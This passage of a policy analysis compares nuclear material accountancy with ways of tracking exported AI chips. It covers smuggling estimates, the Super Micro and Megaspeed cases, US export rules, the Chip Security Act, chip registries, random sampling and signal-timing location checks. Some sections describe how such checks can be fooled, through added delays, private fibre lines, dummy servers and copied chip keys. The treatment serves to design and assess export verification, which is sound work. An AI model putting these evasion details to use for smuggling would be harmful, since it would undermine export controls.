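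Investigators have traced far smaller sums. C4ADS, a non-profit that researches illicit trade, examined deals from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is about one five-hundredth of the $7 billion implied for 2024 alone. The gap shows how much of the larger figure is extrapolation, but does not refute it, because smugglers hide their deals.

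### Why the number is not an inventory difference

The government has neither a book inventory of controlled chips abroad nor a physical inventory to subtract from it. Even if it had both, some of the missing chips would have broken down or been scrapped, and the government could not tell these from smuggled ones without a record of disposals.

Grunewald and Fist started their estimate with reports of chips in China, and in most cases could not say whose stock the chips had come from. AEC inspectors had the opposite problem at Apollo, where they knew that uranium was missing from the plant but could not say where it had gone.

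The method also depends on the share of smuggling that becomes known, which nobody can measure. In an invented example, reporters learn of orders for 14,000 smuggled chips. The total is 28,000 if they hear of half of all smuggled chips, 140,000 if they hear of one in ten, and 420,000 if they hear of one in thirty. An inspector at a fuel plant can work out the standard error by repeating measurements on the same drum, but a researcher cannot repeat the discovery of a smuggling ring. The range of an estimate like this one therefore reflects judgment about how much smuggling remains hidden.

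### Super Micro, Megaspeed and how they came to light

In March 2026 a US grand jury indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The charges involve servers worth billions of dollars.

The defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and stick them on again, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of tighter controls. If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted machines and read their labels could have found everything in order. The inspector would have had to open the servers or switch them on to discover the fraud. The alleged role of a server maker's co-founder also matters, because a server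 maker's records are among the best evidence of where a chip went.

On 25 March prosecutors announced a separate case against two Americans and a Chinese national who allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 a chip, more than five times the price in the 2024 H100 order, so the 600 items may have been servers holding several chips each.

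The inquiry into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has produced no public finding that it diverted chips. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had sent Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads the inquiry, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Singapore is also investigating. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, but this figure does not measure how much of that hardware was diverted. Megaspeed says it follows the law and denies wrongdoing.

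Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in November 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". If that count matched Nvidia's sales, Megaspeed's inventory difference would be zero. But Nvidia, as the seller, had an interest in the result, so its count is no substitute for one by the government.

Huang also had a personal interest. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 8 November, Huang acknowledged an affair with her. He resigned four days later, and the board reinstated him 11 days after that. China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded. The affair is a good reason for someone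 outside Nvidia to check its count, but it is not evidence that any chips went to China.

### Licences, inspections and the November rule

A licence lets the government attach conditions to a sale. Officials may now approve sales of H200 chips to China, but the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the receiving company to screen its customers so that barred users cannot access the chips remotely. The bureau would find it hard to check this, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China, so there may be little to check for now.

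Outside China, officials can make an end-use check, visiting a buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, the bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. They calculated that three reported cases had probably earned smugglers more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

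Investigators have also hidden trackers in some shipments. A tracker can help prosecutors by showing where a crate went and who received it. Officials choose suspicious shipments to track, so they could not use the share that was diverted to estimate smuggling as a whole.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires more of exporters. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, an exporter that supplies a foreign data centre must obtain information about how the centre checks its customers, including whether any have Chinese owners or controllers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the bureau presumes the exporter knew that the centre exceeded the rule's limit on remote computing power for Chinese companies, and the shipment needs a licence.

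Several provisions deal with ways around the limit. The bureau counts sites as one if a network joins them into a single pool, so a data-centre company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between them. Unlinked sites are counted separately, but training one large model across them would be harder. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains advanced models for a Chinese company. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the provider files a report.

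The rule also requires foundries and packaging firms to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if the bureau has not approved or authorised the company that designed them. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a separate bill passed by the House, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips as well as the chips themselves.

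The bureau also maintains in the rule that its older controls on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered cases where a Chinese company was the buyer behind the scenes or used most of a data centre's computing power from abroad. It told companies that had read those controls more narrowly to disclose their violations. Holland & Knight describes this as an expansive "clarification". If companies respond, the government may learn about past shipments that nobody had counted as diversion.

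### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require a check on chips after they reach the buyer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. A longer version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources said the chip bills had changed very little.

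| Term | U.S. Senate, May 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that allows a reliable check for diversion to a country of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports of trouble | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The Commerce Department may require reports when a check fails |
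| Record of locations and end users | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply information for the record, if asked | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, securing or exporting the chip |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the requirement harms American competitiveness |

The 2026 text lets the department choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. The second is a periodic statement by an American company, or another company the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. The company must show that it has continuous control over the chips and their repair and disposal. The third is a signal check, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges messages with the chip to test whether it is where it should be. The department may also accept other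 methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

These options provide very different levels of assurance. An inspector on site can look inside the server, and a signal check at least requires a response from the chip. A company's statement is reliable only if the company is honest and keeps accurate records, although the requirement for continuous control would exclude a firm that resells its servers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text does not go that far, because the department could accept audits and statements without tagging any chips.

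The department would have to report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to propose, issue a draft rule within 270 days and finish the rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. Two years after enactment, and then once a year for three years, the department would have to check whether better mechanisms were available. It could take up to two years after a review to require them.

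The provision on failed checks is the weakest. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell the bureau when, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a country of concern. If the department left that duty out, a company could learn that some of its chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under this section to report it. Nuclear fuel companies that cannot explain a shortage by a set deadline have to report it.

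The record of locations and end users, which would be the nearest thing to a national chip registry, is optional too. If the department built one, it could demand information from every firm in the supply chain, not only from licence holders. Chips inside the United States would be exempt from the Act. Chips already abroad would come under the main requirement only when someone re-exported or transferred them, so the requirement would not cover the H100s that smugglers took to China in 2024.

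### The companies' objections and the vote in Congress

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia weakened this objection in the week of Huang's Senate hearing in December 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from its own data and from network delays. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

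Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the number that may have reached China in 2024 alone. Nvidia had not been automatically receiving location data from every customer that used the software. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so a missing signal is informative only if Nvidia or the government has a register of the chips that should be sending one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. The objection applies more strongly to the 2025 bill, which required location verification in every exported chip. The 2026 text does not oblige the department to require kill switches, hardware changes or anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security, and it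 allows audits instead. But it does not forbid the department from going further, and any software that reports from inside a data centre needs careful protection.

Trade groups also say that mandatory tracking would put off foreign buyers and cede sales to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD told officials that overly broad restrictions could push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report. That argument applies more to export bans than to tracking, since an honest buyer in Malaysia could still buy a tracked chip. The companies did seek changes to the Chip Security Act, though, and buyers who dislike American surveillance might well look elsewhere. The 2026 text therefore includes a waiver. To use it, the department must find that the requirement places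 an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it is inconsistent with national security, and that other major exporting countries have not dealt with the spread of foreign chips outside the rules. It must also send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using the waiver.

The bill has had wide support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report posted by Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills due to enter the Senate's defence bill. After the Megaspeed story broke, Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act with Huizenga, wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China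 export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Act was not yet law because Congress had not passed the bill. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for the last half century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

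## Which methods of nuclear accountancy work for chips?

To keep a material balance for AI chips, a government would need a list of the chips and a way to check that each one is at its listed location. The United States has neither for chips abroad, but most of the parts of such a system already exist. These parts are better at locating chips than the AEC's methods were at locating uranium, but much worse at showing who is using the chips.

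### The steps of the balance

For a data-centre company or a whole country, the balance is a matter of counting:

chips that should be present = chips at the last check + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped

An inspector compares this number with the chips actually found. Each step in a fuel plant's accounts has a counterpart.

| Uranium | Chips | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing and sampling | Serial number, and a secret key inside the chip | Someone moves the label or extracts the key |
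| Book inventory | Registry of each chip's owner and location | Chips sold before the registry began are not in it |
| Transfer form signed by shipper and receiver | Matching reports from seller and buyer | Seller and buyer lie together |
| Known losses | Reports of broken and scrapped chips | An owner reports a working chip as broken |
| Physical inventory | Inspections, return requests and signal timing | Dummy servers, or chips that are switched off |
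| Inventory difference | List of chips that nobody can produce | Some are missing for innocent reasons |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Ansari describes a chip registry as analogous to nuclear material accountancy and thinks the registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

### What is easier with chips

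Chips can be counted individually, so a data centre has no holdup (material stuck in equipment) and no weighing error that grows with the size of the stock. Counting therefore removes most of the errors that kept the AEC from accounting for the uranium at Apollo, and an auditor who finds 25 chips missing has their serial numbers.

Slow theft is hard to detect in a fuel plant, but slow theft of chips is no harder to notice than fast theft, because a missing chip stays on the list until someone finds it or shows what happened to it. A thief also cannot take a small part of each chip, as Smirnov did with uranium at Luch. And different customers' chips cannot blend together, as uranium did in NUMEC's scrap line.

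Chips don't emit the radiation or shed the particles that help inspectors find uranium. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that chips are designed products rather than inert substances, so their makers can build in features that help verify them.

### Telling a real chip from a copy

An inspector has to confirm that a chip is the one on the list, and a printed serial number is weak evidence of that. In the Super Micro case, which also involved alleged dummy servers, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check in advance who will meet them, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

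A stronger check uses cryptography. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature without learning the secret. A dummy server doesn't have the key, so it fails the test even if its labels are convincing. The chip has to be switched on for the test, which takes longer than reading a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and the signature as confirmation.

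### The registry as a book inventory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but the bureau does require them of data-centre operators it has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each sale. These operators report twice a year, as the AEC's licensees did on their uranium.

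A registry would extend this to everyone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests recording each chip's identifier, the company that bought it and where it is deployed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau run the registry and include re-exports from third countries, but they doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate.

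Other designs differ mainly in who keeps the list. Ansari cites a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues to record chips worldwide on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single government or company could quietly rewrite, though a smuggler could still make a false entry. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an audited registry as part of a treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, among the states that make advanced chips.

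In any of these designs, the factory can make the first entry. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips of this class in 2023. A registry that starts at the factory would include every chip before its first sale, whereas a government can mine and enrich uranium without telling anyone.

After that, the registry depends on reports of sales. If only the seller has to report, the seller can name an innocent company as the buyer and send the chips elsewhere. If the registry also requires the buyer to confirm each serial number, the false sale shows up when the named company says it bought nothing. The AEC's transfer forms worked the same way. Both systems can fail if a dishonest buyer and seller agree on a false report.

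Smugglers already use a version of this. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally before they go on to China. The first sale is genuine, so the seller's and buyer's reports would match. The registry would correctly record the buyer, but that company may since have disappeared.

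Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of invoices and shipping papers as low in effectiveness, because smugglers can forge documents and chips pass through a large network of small resellers. They consider tracing every sale impractical.

Chips also leave the stock when they break. A study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 controlled chips a year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 a year. If it reported 900 broken and sold the 450 that still worked, its books would balance, just as Luch's did when Smirnov took uranium that the plant had allowed for as waste. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the owner to hand in each broken chip, which is much easier than collecting uranium that went down a drain.

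### Checking the list by sample

Nobody can inspect every chip, but because chips are separate objects, a small random sample can reveal that many are missing. In an invented example, a registry lists 100,000 chips in one country, and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

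If only 100 chips are missing, the same 300 checks find a gap about 26 percent of the time. It takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent again. The size of the stock hardly matters if the percentage missing stays the same. If a million chips were in the country and 1 percent were missing, 300 checks would still be enough.

An inspector who knows how smugglers work can catch them with fewer checks. Suppose that 100 companies own 1,000 chips each and that one of them is a shell company that has sold its entire stock. Checking one chip at every company is certain to expose it, with 100 checks instead of 300. But if every company had sold 10 chips, this method would have only about a 63 percent chance of finding a missing chip, so inspectors would need to use both methods.

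Travel is the main cost, since 300 randomly chosen chips could be in dozens of buildings. Avellar and Grunewald describe two cheaper substitutes. In one, an auditor directs a data centre's staff over live video and tells them which rack to open, so that they cannot prepare a recording. This is weaker than a visit because AI tools can fake video in real time.

The bureau could also draw serial numbers from the registry and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. The deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from China. In the invented example, the bureau would request 300 chips, fewer than the roughly 450 that owners would replace in a normal year. Embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a relabelled chip, so the researchers suggest starting in a few high-risk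 places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Nobody has tried this for export controls. IAEA inspectors do something similar when they take samples of nuclear material away for analysis, but they never ask a plant to ship them a whole fuel assembly within two days.

### Signal timing

An inspector can also check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long the chip takes to respond. The method has four steps.

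1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The server works out the farthest the chip could be.

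Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds to reach the chip, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because cables bend and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Nobody can remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away.

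IAPS illustrates this with network measurements from a server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply in about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 kilometres of the server and rules out China. If the owner resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, an area that includes both Japan and China.

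The slow answer means the regulator cannot confirm that the chip is in Japan, but it does not prove that the chip is in China. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so even over a straight cable a chip in Shanghai could not answer in less than 13.6 milliseconds. A regulator could set the limit at 12 milliseconds and treat any chip that takes longer as unconfirmed. IAPS recommends such hard limits because the owner then gains nothing by delaying the answer.

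The test is more useful farther from the border. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could accept answers that take up to 18 milliseconds and still rule out China. IAPS gives Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia as a hard case because they are only about 100 kilometres apart. A server in Gdansk would need an answer within 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, and ordinary internet equipment can easily add more delay than that.

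Locating a chip whose position nobody has declared is harder. The signal delay from each of several landmarks defines a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. To narrow that area, researchers try to estimate the actual distance from the delay, but the odd routes internet traffic takes make this unreliable. IAPS found that a signal from Seoul took about as long to reach Shanghai as Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements to find the most likely area instead.

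These estimates are easier to fool than a simple distance limit. An owner who delays the replies to some landmarks but not others can shift the estimated position. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved it by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A private fibre line can make a chip seem nearer than it is, because the estimate assumes the usual internet delays. IAPS puts the rent for one strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. An attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could move the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

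The hard limit already assumes a perfect cable, so a private line does not break it. A radio or laser link could, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre. Allowing for this would raise the 5-millisecond limit from 500 to 750 kilometres. But IAPS thinks chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail the check more than half the time.

### Demonstrations and costs

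Developers have tested the method on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google, so landmarks need not be special machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. A test with a cooperative owner shows that the timing works, but not how the system would perform if the owner tried to cheat.

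IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would cover the world and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald now expect the servers alone to cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure would buy about 250 H100s at the price in the 2024 smuggling order.

Researchers disagree more about how soon signal timing could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald include it among the methods that could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it highly feasible but allows two to four years.

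### Chips that cannot answer and keys that someone has copied

A chip cannot reply while it is switched off, in a warehouse or in a crate. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, so the method cannot detect a diversion as it happens, when detection would help most, but it can reveal the diversion afterwards. If a registry shows that a data centre in Malaysia received 2,000 chips in March and none of them has replied by June, someone should visit. If a smuggler keeps the chips off the internet altogether, they will stay on the list of chips that have never replied.

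A copied secret key would do more damage. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. A laboratory with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer with the copied key in Malaysia, where it would answer every challenge on time while the real chip worked in China, and the records would show no gap to investigate.

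Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the processors inside a chip race each other to increase a counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. The maker would record the results for many random starting values before selling the chip, and a server would later have the chip rerun the program with one of those values.

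In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs. Twenty-four chips are too few to show that the method could tell a million apart. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that the results stay the same as chips age or heat up.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run of the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make the chip run 1 percent faster, the answer would arrive 29 milliseconds early, and the chip could be 2,900 kilometres farther away without the answer seeming late. Tee and Happel recognise that a cheat could use a speed-up to move the chip. To work for signal timing, the fingerprint would have to run much faster or be almost impossible to speed up.

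### How many silent chips are normal?

Suppose a registry lists a million chips and 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, are always silent for innocent reasons, such as being broken, in storage or in a building with network faults. If smugglers take another 1,000 and keep them offline, the regulator sees 6,000 silent chips.

The extra 1,000 stand out only if the usual number is steady. If each chip failed independently of the others, the total would typically vary by only about 70, and a rise of 1,000 would be obvious. But one power cut or software update can silence thousands of chips at once. If the share of chips that go silent for innocent reasons moves between 0.4 and 0.6 percent from month to month, a total of 6,000 is normal. Consistent measurement errors in a fuel plant cause a similar problem, because they do not cancel out however many drums the staff weigh.

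Every silent chip has a number and an owner, which gives the regulator an advantage the AEC lacked. One in six of the 6,000 silent chips has been diverted, so an inspector who asks the owners to produce 17 of them, chosen at random, has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one diverted chip. Sampling from the whole million would take about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Signal timing is therefore more useful for deciding which chips to inspect than for replacing inspectors.

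### Using a chip without moving it

When a company in China uses chips in Malaysia over a network, the chips' owner, serial numbers and location stay the same, so they would pass both an inspection and the timing test. But if the company is barred, this is still diversion, because the chips are serving an unauthorised user.

Inspectors of enrichment plants and data centres both need to detect forbidden use of a declared site. At an enrichment plant, they can detect secret production of highly enriched uranium by measuring the share of uranium-235 in the gas or in dust from the plant. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computation.

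The nearest equivalent to a material balance is compute accounting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a check in which an inspector estimates a data centre's total computing and subtracts the declared uses. If little is left over, the data centre cannot have run a large secret job. They suggest using sensors outside the chips, so that the inspector doesn't have to trust the chips' own records.

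A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its customer records, idle time and repairs account for 92.5 percent of them, 540,000 chip-hours are unexplained. That is the output of 750 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, running continuously for the month. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.25 percent of its chip-hours to rule out the same use.

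Measuring computing power, unlike counting chips, raises the same difficulty as accounting for bulk nuclear material. The amount left unexplained grows with the size of the data centre unless the measurements improve at the same rate. Electricity meters give a rough total, but Ansari points out that a weather simulation can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and that nobody has published how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

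Even a perfect balance would not show who the customers are. If a Chinese company rents chips through a shell company in Singapore, the data centre can declare the hours and its accounts will still balance. The check therefore has to include the customer's identity, which nuclear accountants leave to other officials. Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching company filings for hidden owners before a sale, but they note that this does not work as continuous monitoring. They also propose audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can still split its work among several others. Auditors would therefore have to compare records across companies.

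Monitoring the work done on the chips might reveal a false customer. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, according to Ansari. Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work, and it could show only that a customer was training a model, which most customers are allowed to do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes watching the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. A remote customer must use that link, but the traffic also contains everyone else's private data.

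*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips when inspectors cannot verify what they are doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. This is a familiar task for nuclear inspectors, since an unpowered chip in a sealed rack is much like a sealed can of uranium. But few owners would accept it outside an emergency, because they could not use their chips.

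### Research that borrows from nuclear inspectors

In his 2023 study of nuclear treaties, Baker found that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and had caught the few serious violations states were known to have attempted. The earlier, weaker IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including Iraq's.

Krawec and Ansari went through individual tools in more detail. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 IAEA methods and looked for an AI version of each. The AI version of the material list that a nuclear plant must submit is a "hardware inventory report", in which a data centre would declare its chips, servers and networking equipment. She rates its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand it. She rates a public database of news, patents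 and shipping data as much more feasible, because independent researchers could build one without permission.

Her objection is weaker for export controls. The United States already has a bureau that can attach conditions to sales, and these could include a hardware report. The bureau's authority over a data centre in Malaysia depends on its operator wanting to keep buying American chips, while the IAEA has agreements that oblige governments to let inspectors in.

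The researchers disagree more about monitoring what chips do than about counting them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after about five years of serious effort. States would need special verification equipment in data centres and a jointly checked facility for running confidential tests. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Baker's earlier optimism was conditional on methods for inspecting chips without exposing their owners' data, and those methods are still unfinished.

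He also advised governments to begin with a limited system and extend it later, as they had with nuclear inspections, which covered research reactors before other plants. For chips, they could begin with a registry and random checks of exports. The system's coverage would depend on where chips are made. As long as a few factories in cooperating countries make nearly all advanced chips, an undeclared data centre must get most of its chips from the registered stock, and missing chips would be a reason to look for it. If China learns to make comparable chips in large numbers, it could fill a secret data centre without any registered chips going missing.

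## Would government ownership of chips prevent diversion?

A registry and random inspections could work no matter who owned the chips. The US government went further with enriched uranium and owned all of it until 1964. Congress could in principle do the same with AI chips, though none of the three chip bills in the 2026 defence package would.

### Three arrangements compared

The government could own chips and keep them in its laboratories. It could own them and let contractors hold them, as the AEC did with the uranium at Apollo. Or firms could own the chips while the government tracked them, the approach the Chip Security Act moves toward. In each case, the table assumes that the government keeps a full list of the chips, which it does not do now.

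| | Government owns and holds | Government owns, contractor holds | Firm owns, government tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could divert chips | Employees, or researchers who share their accounts | The contractor, its staff or its customers | The owner, its staff or its customers |
| Who would notice | The machine's operators | The contractor, then government inspectors | The owner, then government inspectors |
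| How soon | Within hours if the chip was running, otherwise at the next count | At the next count or the end of the lease, unless the contractor reports it | After a failed signal check or at the next inspection |
| What the law could do | Punish the thief | Punish the thief, bill the contractor and take back the remaining chips | Punish the exporter, fine the firm and refuse new licences |

Operators of a government supercomputer would notice the theft of a chip in use sooner than the theft of a spare from a storeroom, because they spread one job over thousands of chips and a missing chip shows up as a fault. An insider could still steal chips, as an engineer at Luch stole uranium. Contractors also run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so even there the government has less control over the records than over the building. Government custody would prevent most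 smuggling, but mainly by ending most of the trade. If the chips never left Tennessee, buyers in Malaysia could not resell them or use them to build data centres.

The firm holding the chips, whether a contractor or a private owner, is both the best placed to divert them and the first to know when they are missing. A private owner has good reason to call the police if its staff steal the chips, but no reason to tell anyone if it sold them to a smuggler. Government ownership mostly affects what officials can do once they learn that chips are missing.

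### What title adds

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale to a shell company, which then owns the chips. If the government owned every chip, no holder could lawfully sell one. Anyone who advertised an H100 on a Chinese marketplace would be offering stolen goods, and a distributor in Singapore could not claim to have bought its stock legally.

That protection is weaker abroad. Some legal systems let a buyer who paid a fair price in good faith keep goods that the seller had no right to sell. A Chinese court would probably not return chips that the US government had been trying to keep out of China.

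An owner can also take chips back without proving that anyone broke the law, as long as the lease allows it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has no such right. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it receives elsewhere. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them, at least until further notice. This was partly leniency, since the bureau can forbid firms to deal in illegally exported goods. But to get the chips back, it would have had to go to court or get the holder's consent.

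If the government owned the chips, prosecutors could also charge people who diverted them with theft of public property, which carries up to ten years in prison. A wilful breach of export law already carries up to twenty, but theft might be easier to prove, because a data-centre manager who sold leased chips could hardly claim to have thought they were his, whereas an exporter can claim not to have known that a sale needed a licence.

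### What title leaves out

The government could own chips without having its own list of them. The Defense Department owned the F-35's spare parts but had no record of its own to check its contractors against. Government ownership also does not ensure that the chips are guarded, and it can give whoever holds them a reason not to report a shortage if they would have to pay for it.

How much a firm must pay for a lost chip matters more than who owns the chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and a smuggler will pay $50,000 for it. A firm that buys the chip and resells it to the smuggler makes $20,000. A firm that leases the chip from the government, sells it to the smuggler, reports it destroyed and pays the government $30,000 also makes $20,000. The AEC's charge for lost uranium put NUMEC in much the same position, so the company had little more reason to protect the material than a private owner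 would have had.

Supporters of government ownership can answer that the AEC made poor use of its rights as owner. It priced uranium far below what a state without an enrichment plant would have paid, and it tolerated years of poor surveys without stationing a resident inspector at Apollo. A government could lease chips for a fixed term, require the holder to return every chip at the end, working or broken, and charge $200,000 for each one missing. The firm in the example would then lose $150,000 on each chip it sold.

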